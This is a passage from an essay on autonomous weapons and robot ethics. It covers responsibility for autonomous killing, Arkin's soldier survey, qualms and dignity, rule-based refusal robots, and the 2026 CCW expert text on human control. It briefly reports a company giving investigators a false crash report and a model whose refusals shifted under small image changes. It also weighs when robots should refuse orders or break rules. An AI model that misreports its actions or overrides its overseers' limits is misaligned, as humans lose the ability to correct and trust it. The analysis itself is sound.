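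Under product liability law in many countries, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that anybody was careless or intended harm. This rule suits driverless cars fairly well. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after its car killed her in Tempe.

Product liability law works poorly for weapons. A family in a war zone would have to find the maker, find a court willing to hear the case and show that the weapon was defective, even though it may have worked as the buyer asked. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* also protects contractors who build to precise government specifications and disclose the dangers they know about. This protection resembles Sparrow's third premise, because a maker that gives a proper warning passes responsibility to the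 army. Compensation would also not settle whether anyone deserved blame.

The most persuasive reply is to blame people for the decision to deploy. An officer who cannot predict a weapon's next target can still know what kind of mistakes it makes and roughly how often. Suppose tests show that a drone hits civilians in 1 of every 200 strikes. An officer who orders 1,000 strikes should expect about five such mistakes, and cannot plausibly call them unforeseeable just because the software picked the victims. Armies already hold gunners responsible for where they aim, although no gunner decides exactly where each shell lands.

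By this reasoning, crude weapons leave the smallest gap. If the people who ran the Bakhmut test expected the drones to kill everything they detected, they could have foreseen any civilian deaths. The gap is wider when a sophisticated weapon that has worked well in every test does something nobody anticipated. Even then, the death may have been an accident for which the officer is blameless, rather than a case where someone ought to be to blame but nobody can be.

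The law only partly supports this reasoning. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out that international criminal law generally requires intent tied to a particular attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that the experts' report under discussion in Geneva assigned no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

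The same article asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, given that the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. This seems to excuse the operators too readily, because they chose to send explosive drones at a petrol station in a city, and a court can examine that choice whether or not they knew who was nearby. Just Security's case of a swarm sent against a tank formation that has since scattered is harder. If the swarm hits an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers the attack.

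### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to close the gap at the design stage. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they proposed that people have meaningful control of a machine if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
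- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine understands what it can do, and also understands that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

A machine could meet both conditions with nobody watching, provided it reliably acted on the right reasons and a properly informed person was responsible for it. A supervisor with 1.5 seconds for each drone might approve every strike without meeting either condition, because the approval changes nothing and the supervisor may not know how the software chooses targets.

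The drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia appears to have failed on tracking. Anyone who cared about the people sheltering below had good reason to turn it away, but its software apparently looked for propane tanks and could not respond to that reason. If the operators did not care about civilians, the drone may have tracked *their* reasons well enough. That is a weakness in the theory unless "relevant" reasons include those the law of war requires people to have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do intend a moral standard, so a weapon that obeys a murderer would not count as under meaningful control for that reason alone.

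The tracing condition looks easier to satisfy here. Somebody selected the petrol station, and somebody trained the software to recognise tanks. They could understand that the drone had no pilot and that people live in cities. Outsiders do not know their names, which makes prosecution difficult, but an unidentified person can still be responsible. The condition would not be met if each person understood only a part, for example if the programmers did not know where the drones would fly and the operators did not know how often they crashed.

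Uber's car in Tempe also failed on tracking. Uber wanted its car to avoid pedestrians, but its software made no allowance for someone crossing where Herzberg did. On tracing, the theory allows responsibility to lead to several people. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, knew that her job was to watch the road. But the Uber managers and engineers who had chosen to delay braking and switch off Volvo's emergency system understood the car's weaknesses much better than she could have, so responsibility leads at least as clearly to them as to her.

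The two conditions are therefore useful for examining a system before anyone uses it, but less so for assigning punishment, because they do not specify how much understanding is enough or how to divide blame among several people who each had some understanding.

### Why the nearest operator gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish observed that blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared such operators to the crumple zone of a car, which deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Official and public accounts of both focused on human error, although confusing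 equipment had contributed.

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the Tempe crash. No manager or engineer faced charges, but the following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Much of this fits Elish's description. The NTSB had found that Uber's safety culture contributed to the crash. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which left Vasquez to monitor both the road and the system alone. Uber could check on its operators through cameras inside the cars but seldom did. It also relied on a person to stay alert for hours while the car mostly drove itself, which people are known to do poorly.

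It was still reasonable to hold Vasquez partly responsible. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Her lawyers disputed this and said she had been checking work messages on another device. Either way, she had a brake pedal, a clear duty to watch the road and several seconds to act, which gave her far more control than the supervisor of ten drones would have. The outcome was unfair because Uber, whose decisions made an inattentive operator so dangerous, faced no criminal charge.

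The driver did not bear all the consequences. Uber also paid a settlement, suspended its tests and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Nor are human operators always blamed. Soldiers who follow their training and rules are harder to blame than a driver looking at a phone, and the official findings on the Patriot did not make scapegoats of the crews, although they were closer to the trigger than anyone.

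A driverless taxi has no operator at the wheel for prosecutors to charge. After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, federal prosecutors charged the company, which agreed in 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The charge was for giving investigators a false report that left out the dragging, not for the pedestrian's injuries.

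## Is it better or worse that a robot has no qualms?

A qualm, a felt moral reluctance, can prevent harm, whereas blame comes after it. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a nurse whose chief physician orders her to medicate an unwilling patient. She knows the patient can do without the drug and refuses out of concern for the patient's right to choose. The article then raises the question of whether it would matter if the nurse were a robot.

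The nurse's reluctance stops an act that would wrong the patient. It also alerts the physician that the rule "follow the doctor's orders" does not fit the situation, which gives the physician a chance to reconsider. Finally, it shows regard for the patient, who learns that somebody took the objection seriously.

A robot could do the stopping with a line of code that blocks any drug a patient has declined. Signalling that a rule fits a situation badly is harder to program, since nobody can list every such situation in advance. Regard may be impossible for a machine if it requires feeling something. Whether robots are better or worse for having no qualms therefore depends on which of these jobs matters most in a given task, and on what else people felt while doing it, such as the fear and rage that soldiers feel as well as reluctance.

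### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that armed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who it is facing. It has no anger that could lead it to attack a village. It also need not suffer from scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their crimes.

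His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, run by the Army's medical service:

- About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property without need.
- Fewer than half (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines) thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.
- 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
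- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.
- 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

People with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as people with low levels. More than a quarter of those surveyed had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do.

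A later count of the soldiers' answers looks worse. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report that 13% of the 1,320 soldiers had needlessly damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. Only 44% agreed that they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person, compared with the 55% Arkin's figure implies. The two counts may treat unanswered questions differently, but both support Arkin's point that some soldiers behave badly.

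### Would robots do better?

A robot without emotions could still wrongly kill more civilians than soldiers do. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill five civilians in every 1,000 encounters, two out of fear or anger and three through honest mistakes. A robot would avoid the first two deaths, but if it killed six civilians by mistake, the total would still be higher. Arkin's figures cover anger, attitudes and loyalty, but not how often soldiers or robots misidentify people. He lists better recognition of fighters and civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain.

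The survey also measured behaviour that most robots are incapable of. A drone cannot kick anyone, for example, so the fact that it never does would not count in its favour.

Arkin lists many causes of war crimes from earlier studies. Removing emotion deals with some of them and leaves others as they were:

| Cause in Arkin's list | Would a robot without emotions remove it? |
|---|---|
| Revenge after heavy losses | Yes |
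| Frustration | Yes |
| Pleasure in killing | Yes |
| Poor training | Only if its developers train and test the software well |
| No clearly defined enemy | No, the software has to classify the same people |
| Unclear orders | No, and a robot may be worse at asking what they mean |
| Pressure for a high body count | No, a commander can lower the certainty the robot needs before firing |

Combat itself may also explain part of the link between anger and misconduct. Warner's team found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the strongest predictor of unethical behaviour. Heavy fighting could both anger soldiers and put them in more situations where they can do wrong. A robot in the same fighting would face those situations too, even though it would not get angry.

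Soldiers' behaviour can also change. In late 2007 and early 2008, a US commander in Iraq had a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers take 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training. Their own leaders ran it, using clips from war films such as *Platoon* to start discussions. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of randomly chosen soldiers before and after the training. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

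There was no untrained brigade for comparison, so a quieter few months could explain part of the change. Soldiers who had just had a lecture on reporting misconduct may also have given the answers they thought their officers wanted. But if an hour or so of discussion achieved even half of that improvement, the soldiers of 2006 are too low a standard for robots, which should be compared with soldiers whom an army has seriously tried to train.

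Errors also spread differently among robots than among people. Roughly nine in ten of those surveyed reported no mistreatment, so most units had people who might restrain or report the others. A thousand drones running the same software share its faults, and none would object to what the others did.

A deeper objection is that anger may not drive the worst crimes. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Its organisers did not need to be angry. Arkin lists genocidal thinking, punishment and calculated advantage among people's reasons for killing civilians, but replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true of the drone, but the people who launch it can have any of those motives, and it would carry out their plan without hesitating. Arkin's case is therefore much stronger for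 violence by a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint than for violence ordered as policy.

### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives the best-known example of soldiers holding back when they may have been entitled to shoot. He was hiding with a small team on a mountain in Afghanistan, near the Pakistani border, when a girl of about five or six came up from a village with goats. She walked slowly around the soldiers, often glancing their way. They later realised that a chirping sound they had heard came from a radio. She was scouting for Taliban fighters, who arrived soon after she left.

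When the team later discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting the girl. Yet in Scharre's reading of the law of war, anyone who scouts for the enemy is taking part in the fighting and becomes a lawful target, whatever their age, so a robot that attacked every lawful target would have killed her.

The law permits attacks on enemy scouts but doesn't require them, so a robot could comply with the law and still spare her. Arkin's governor would fire only if one of its rules required an attack. But if a commander had entered a rule requiring attacks on enemy scouts, nothing else would stop it from firing. Clearer evidence that she was scouting would make things worse, because the rule would apply more firmly.

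An engineer who had read Scharre's book could add a rule against firing at small children. The rule would save this girl and probably others, but it would also stop the robot from defending a unit against a child firing a rifle. Someone would then need to write an exception, and perhaps an exception to that. The soldiers needed no rule about goats or radios, because they were reluctant to shoot and could see from this that applying the general rule about scouts would be terrible here.

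In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, because applying any rule well takes sensitivity and imagination that the rule doesn't contain. They conclude that a robot that works from rules will make moral mistakes even when it has all the facts right.

This seems right about the governor but less clearly right about language models, which do not work through a list of rules and have learned from a great deal of writing about children and war. A language model might well answer that nobody should shoot the girl, but it may not do so reliably. It would need to give the same answer whether she had two goats or three, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 dropped about a fifth of its refusals at least once after small changes to the picture.

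Scharre's soldiers also risked their lives by sparing the girl, whose report brought armed men to their position. If she had been 25, they might have been less reluctant to shoot, although the danger and the law would have been the same. People can have qualms because of something that matters, such as her age, but also because of a pretty face or a familiar language.

### Regard for the person killed

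Some critics would object even to an autonomous weapon that never hit anyone it shouldn't. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, set out their case in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council.

Heyns was fair to the robots. They would not act out of revenge, panic or spite, he wrote, and "robots also do not rape". They could let an unknown person fire first and only then fire back, where a soldier might shoot at once to survive. But he thought that a further question overrides all this: whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine determine whom to kill, enemy fighters included. His argument runs roughly as follows:

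1. Killing someone is so grave that a person should deliberate about it and bear the cost of the life lost.
2. A machine has neither morality nor mortality, so it can do neither.
3. Handing the decision to a machine removes the moment at which a person might have deliberated.
4. That is wrong even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

Heyns also placed hope in soldiers sometimes showing an enemy more grace than the law requires, which a machine built to meet the minimum standard cannot do. Error rates don't measure this difference.

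Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes a similar argument from dignity, the idea that every person has a worth nobody may violate. It argues that an autonomous weapon kills without being able to understand the value of a life, and that its software reduces the target to data points. The group concedes that soldiers and police also violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that people, unlike machines, can uphold them. Common Dreams quotes the report as saying that the dignity objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

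Missiles and artillery shells have no qualms either, and a gunner who fires a shell at a map reference ten miles away knows nothing about the individuals there. Heller (2023) argues that the critics compare robots with an idealised human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. When actual soldiers are firing at warm shapes on a screen, replacing them with a robot removes less regard for the people targeted than the critics suppose.

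*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), an answer to Heller, replies that the argument rests on machines taking over a role that used to require human judgement, whether or not they make decisions as people do. The missile is different because it replaced only the gunner's physical work, while a person still chose the target and could have refused. Software that chooses the target replaces that person. This is a good distinction, but it counts against the old-fashioned landmine at least as much as against the drone.

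Purves and colleagues' second objection starts with a hypothetical sociopath who joins the army and kills only lawful targets, but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about an army that had a policy of recruiting such soldiers, even if they broke no rules. Purves and colleagues argue that this unease is justified because doing right includes acting for the right reasons. An autonomous weapon does not act for moral reasons, so deploying one amounts to adopting such a policy.

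They accept an odd result of their argument, which is that a mine that can tell soldiers from civilians faces an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the first selects its victims. But they think the lives saved by a more discriminating weapon could outweigh this objection. Heyns does not allow this. If soldiers would wrongly kill 50 civilians in a campaign and robots 30, Heyns's view would still rule out the robots, even though they would kill 20 fewer civilians.

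That position is hard to defend to the families of the 20. Regard matters a good deal to someone who is alive to notice it, like the nurse's patient, but a man killed by a shell gains little from the gunner's unhappiness about it. The dignity argument is more persuasive as a claim about what kind of killing a society should make easy. It is strongest in Heyns's hope for grace, because a soldier's mercy leaves somebody alive.

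### Soldiers who will not fire

Soldiers' reluctance also limits what rulers can do with an army. In *AI weapons systems are already here* (2026), Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, gives the example of Egypt in 2011. President Hosni Mubarak fell once the army made clear that it would not fire on the protesters in Tahrir Square. Roth writes that robots "would have had no such qualms" and that Mubarak might have stayed in power if he had had them.

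A ruler who wants to shoot into a crowd ordinarily needs hundreds of people to obey, many of whom may have relatives in it. With armed robots, the ruler needs only a few operators and technicians. They can refuse too, but it is easier to find ten willing people than a thousand, and easier to replace anyone who refuses. This problem would exist even if the robots made no mistakes, and better sensors would make it worse.

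Soldiers' reluctance is not a reliable safeguard. In August 2013, Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in a single day. Disobedience can also serve bad ends. The Egyptian army had removed an elected president the month before, and Heyns repeats the observation that robots do not stage coups. Still, rulers have often had to worry about whether their troops would obey, and an army of robots would largely remove that worry.

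The robots might also provoke violence among people who did not intend any. Human Rights Watch points out that someone facing an armed machine may not know how to behave, and that software could classify signs of fear as a threat. A police officer can relate to a frightened person as another human being, although many have failed to do so. In Arkin's survey for the Army, respondents rated crowd control the least acceptable role for robots.

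A similar argument applies to starting wars. Heyns writes that one restraint on going to war is people's aversion to being killed, losing relatives and killing others, and 69% of Arkin's respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start. If robots halved the deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows the real numbers. Cheap drones and long-range missiles have already weakened the restraint Heyns describes.

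Arkin's paper contains some evidence that people can be deeply reluctant to kill. It cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how the study's author arrived at the 15% figure. Arkin presents this reluctance as one of the difficulties of turning people into fighters, whereas Heyns would presumably find it encouraging.

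Qualms can also protect the guilty. The soldiers who would not report a comrade for killing an innocent person were reluctant to betray a friend. A robot that recorded the killing and sent the video to headquarters would be better without that reluctance. Human Rights Watch warned early on that robots would undermine "non-legal checks" on killing civilians, including compassion (Common Dreams, 2012). Loyalty is also a non-legal influence, but in this case it hinders enforcement of the law.

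### When nobody has a doubt

A qualm helps only if something prompts it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. They had been fighting for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

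Ramos concludes that people must keep making such decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He writes that "AI computes; it does not judge." He concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

His story supports the concession better than the conclusion. Ramos was experienced, trusted good men, and had no reason to hesitate, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A robot with the same inputs would probably have fired too. If its map had also shown every Ranger's position, it might not have fired.

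Ramos's contribution came afterwards. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and seventeen years later he is still writing about it so that others may learn. A drone cannot do that, and its owners may have good reasons to stay quiet. This is a reason to make somebody answerable for the weapon, but that person need not be the one who pulls the trigger.

Some military writers would put the moral choice earlier for that reason. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that experienced operators who know the law of war can use autonomous weapons ethically, given responsible design and suitable controls. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define what human judgement means throughout the engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation.

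An officer planning an attack the evening before can have qualms, and has more time for them than a soldier under fire. The officer may decide against sending drones into a town on market day. Qualms at this stage keep much of their power to stop an attack, and they still involve some regard for the people who live there, since the officer has at least thought about them. But they are little help in noticing that a rule doesn't fit. Scharre's team held back because they could see the girl. An officer who had never imagined a five-year-old scout would have had no qualms about her, and by the time she appeared the drone would already be in the air.

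### What engineers can build instead

The simplest substitute for a qualm is to have the robot do nothing when it is unsure. Arkin's point about self-preservation can be put as a small calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching figure is an attacker, *L* the harm done if the robot holds fire against a real attacker, and *C* the harm of shooting someone innocent. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if:

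*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

For a lone soldier who counts the two deaths equally, *L* and *C* are the same and the threshold is 50%. If losing a robot matters a hundredth as much as killing an innocent person, the threshold is 99%, so a robot alone can wait until it is much more certain. But if it is guarding four soldiers whom the attacker would kill, *L* is four times *C* and the threshold falls to 20%. The law of war is stricter than this calculation, because it requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Still, the calculation shows that how certain a robot needs to be depends on what it is protecting, and on someone choosing the values honestly.

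A robot that holds fire when it is uncertain will stop in some of the cases where a qualm would stop a person. But it will not detect that a rule fits badly, since it could be 99% certain that the girl was scouting and the rule could still be wrong for her case. Nor does it hold fire out of any regard for her. The "guilt" score in Arkin's ethical adaptor is even less useful as a substitute for a qualm, because it rises only after an attack has gone wrong.

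Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, built robots that can reject spoken commands. Before obeying, the robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it can do it now, whether the speaker has the authority to ask, and whether the act would break a rule, such as one against causing damage. In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid standing on a table to walk forward. It refused because the table ended in front of it. When the person promised to catch it, it walked off the edge into their hands.

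This lets the robot stop and, to a useful extent, signal a problem. Because it gives its reason, the person can correct a mistake or supply a missing fact, as the physician can after hearing from the nurse. But the robot detects only the conflicts its designers gave it checks for. It also accepted the promise to catch it without checking whether it was true, so someone who was lying could have got it to walk off the table. An army may not want this feature at all. Lin and colleagues list a robot refusing an otherwise legitimate order among the risks of military robots.

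Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, explains why a list of forbidden acts soon proves inadequate. If a robot's planned act is on the list, the robot does nothing. Doing nothing is sometimes wrong too, so the designer forbids it in those cases. Eventually the robot meets a situation in which every option is forbidden. The designer could then let it pick the option with the highest score, but the score may reflect battery use but not pain.

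Scheutz's example is a robot looking after a largely immobile patient at home. After a very bad night, the patient is in agony and asks for pain medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, but the wireless connection is down. The drug would be harmless, so the robot must either break its rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. A human carer's qualms here would be about obeying the rule. Scheutz expects the carer's choice to depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy they felt, and whether they could later justify breaking the rule.

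A care robot can weigh some moral considerations without feeling qualms. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a small humanoid that reminds patients to take their medicine. It weighs the medicine's benefit, the harm of missing a dose, and the patient's right to refuse. A supervisor, typically a doctor, enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The robot uses this information to calculate when to remind the patient, when to accept a refusal, and when to alert the supervisor.

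If a patient refused an ordinary vitamin, the medication-reminder robot would accept the refusal. For a heart drug, it would wait, remind the patient again, and send an email once the delay became dangerous. This imitates a good nurse's hesitation fairly well, because the robot holds back and alerts someone who can judge the case. It works because the task is narrow and a doctor has supplied the values. The robot's designers write that machines should not make autonomous decisions when ethicists disagree about the answer.

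A robot that relies on alerting a person could not help Scheutz's patient, because it cannot reach anyone. A designer who anticipated a failed connection could let a doctor approve one emergency dose in advance, or give the robot a telephone line as a backup. Both are better than letting the robot decide for itself to give a drug, because a real robot could not be sure that the dose was harmless. But both safeguards depend on somebody foreseeing the emergency.

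Engineers can easily make a robot seem to care about a patient, by having it speak softly or apologise for a delay, but actual regard is what they are least able to supply. Scheutz warns that a patient may grow attached to a robot that helps every day, although the robot can feel nothing in return. Some patients will not mind, and a person in pain may care more about getting a tablet than about whether the robot is sorry. But a patient who wants someone to understand what the night was like still needs a person to visit.

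## Who sets the limits on armed robots?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war already restricts how armies may use them. It places duties on the states and people who build, buy, launch or command the weapons.

### What the law already requires

The detailed rules are mostly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of them matter most for autonomous weapons:

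| Rule | What it requires | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects | Each side in the conflict and everyone who fights for it |
| Proportionality | Refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain | Whoever plans or decides on the attack |
| Precautions | Check the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Planners, commanders and, where they can, the people carrying it out |
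| Weapons review | Determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | The state that develops or acquires it |

Timing makes these rules hard to apply. People judge an attack on the facts they have at launch, but an autonomous weapon selects its target later. Suppose an officer sees at 6:00 that a road carries only army lorries, and launches a drone that may search the road until 7:00. A school bus turns onto it at 6:40. The officer must call off an attack that becomes unlawful, but nobody is watching the road, and the drone may have no receiver. The officer could have complied by limiting the search to 20 minutes, and a court could reasonably blame them for allowing an hour on a road that buses use.

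*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This reading of the law seems right, and the limits can be quite severe. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all may be lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful in a town.

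The United States goes further and argues that autonomy could help armies comply. In a 2018 white paper, it claimed that automated targeting could hit military objects more accurately and with less risk to civilians (Congressional Research Service, 2024). That may be true of some weapons, but armies rarely publish the test results that would show whether it is.

Legal reviews of new weapons are meant to catch those that would break international law, but each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews only of states that have joined it. The United States and Turkey have not, although the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy.

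### The mine ban as a precedent

An anti-personnel mine is the simplest weapon that can strike a person after the people who placed it have left. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Because the treaty defines the banned mines by how they are triggered, applying it doesn't require deciding whether a particular mine could distinguish a soldier from a child. The treaty still allows mines that a soldier sets off by command, since someone can look before firing.

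The treaty can allow or forbid the same device depending on how it is triggered. The Claymore is a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. A soldier can fire it by cable, which the treaty allows, or rig it to a tripwire, which the treaty forbids. A sentry gun with manual and automatic modes poses the same problem, but its mode is a software setting, which an inspector can't see as they could a tripwire.

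The history of the mine ban also matters for the current talks. In 1995 and 1996, governments negotiated over mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Decisions under the CCW require consensus, and the talks produced only restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a full ban about fourteen months later. More than 160 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

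Some of those states have now left because of the threat from Russia: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine was at war and could not leave that way, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

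Countries could leave a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way, just when they expected to need the weapons. Still, the five governments had to announce their decisions and wait half a year, while an army can change a drone's settings without announcing it or waiting.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) borrowed the mine ban's wording for autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules. The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of people can trigger, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The last part matters because software could be set to detect a rifle or a mobile phone, and so in practice to look for whoever is carrying it.

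The second rule would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. These are military whatever they are doing, whereas some civilian objects become lawful targets only temporarily. For example, a bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a drone finds it.

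The two rules would sort the weapons and attacks in this report's earlier cases roughly as follows:

| Weapon | Result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Sentry gun that fires at intruders by itself | Banned, because people trigger it |
| Sentry gun that an operator aims and fires | Unaffected, because it is not autonomous |
| Quadcopters told to destroy everything they recognise, as reportedly near Bakhmut | Banned, because their targets include people |
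| Drone that searches for tanks | Allowed, although it may kill the crew |
| Drone that searches for propane tanks at a petrol station | Prohibited use, because the tanks are not military by nature |
| Interceptor that picks out incoming missiles by itself | Allowed |

The rule allows software to kill a soldier inside a tank but not one on foot. The justification is that software can recognise a tank far more reliably than it can recognise a fighter, and that a soldier who wants to surrender can usually get out of the tank.

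The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, so using a person-detecting gun could break the law even where there are no civilians, as in the strip between the two Koreas. For this reason, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

It has two further reasons. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law permits them to use force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. These arguments are in a sense stronger than the one about surrender, because better software would not remove these risks. However, under the proposal, troops defending a position against infantry could not let a machine fire on its own when jamming cut them off from it, and some of them might die as a result.

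### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. It finished in a session officially dated 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, without intervention by its operator.

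The word "capable" makes the group's description of an autonomous weapon depend on what a system can do, a point Pentagon policy leaves open. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair recorded this understanding and said the group had considered and rejected wording about a system's purpose. On that reading, a drone that can select its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if its owners always require an operator to approve the strike.

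The chair also explained that targets count as chosen by people if the personnel running the attack have picked out a particular group, such as one formation, but not if they have named only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. A drone sent to find "propane tanks" would therefore be autonomous, while one sent against a tank company that scouts had just identified would not. The explanation does not fully settle how this applies if the company scatters, and it is an understanding on the record rather than part of the text.

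Earlier drafts, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required an autonomous weapon's components to be "functionally integrated". The final version requires only that they operate together. The chair said the meaning was the same, but a post on EJIL: Talk! questions this. In a network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a computer elsewhere may pass it to the closest weapon. Under the looser wording, the sensors and the computer might all count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and a state might have to carry out a legal review of each. The negotiators may not have intended this.

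Most of the dispute was about how people must control these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed what paragraph 36 of the draft included:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
- limits on the type of target, area, duration, scale and number of attacks;
- assurance that only a person can change the targets and the limits of the mission;
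- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The final text keeps the principle that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and the chair later said that it still specifies how people exercise them. But it lost a good deal on the last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, report these changes:

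| Subject | Before the last day | In the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Required | Still required |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Required | Removed |
| Traceability and explainability | Required | Removed |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | References removed |
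| Applicable law | All international law | The law of war only |

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document that day, after the cameras were off and campaigners had left, according to the Post. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. Human Rights Watch separately blames both countries for weakening the text, and Austria publicly complained about last-minute changes by "a few delegations", so the Post's account is probably broadly right.

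Removing traceability may do more damage than it seems to, because if investigators cannot find out why a drone attacked a bus, they cannot easily establish whether anybody exercised the required judgement. Cutting the wider body of law matters mainly away from battlefields, because human rights law restrains police.

The text does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. Neither did the July draft, which already omitted a clause from earlier drafts limiting the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, reasoning that a treaty could add both rules later.

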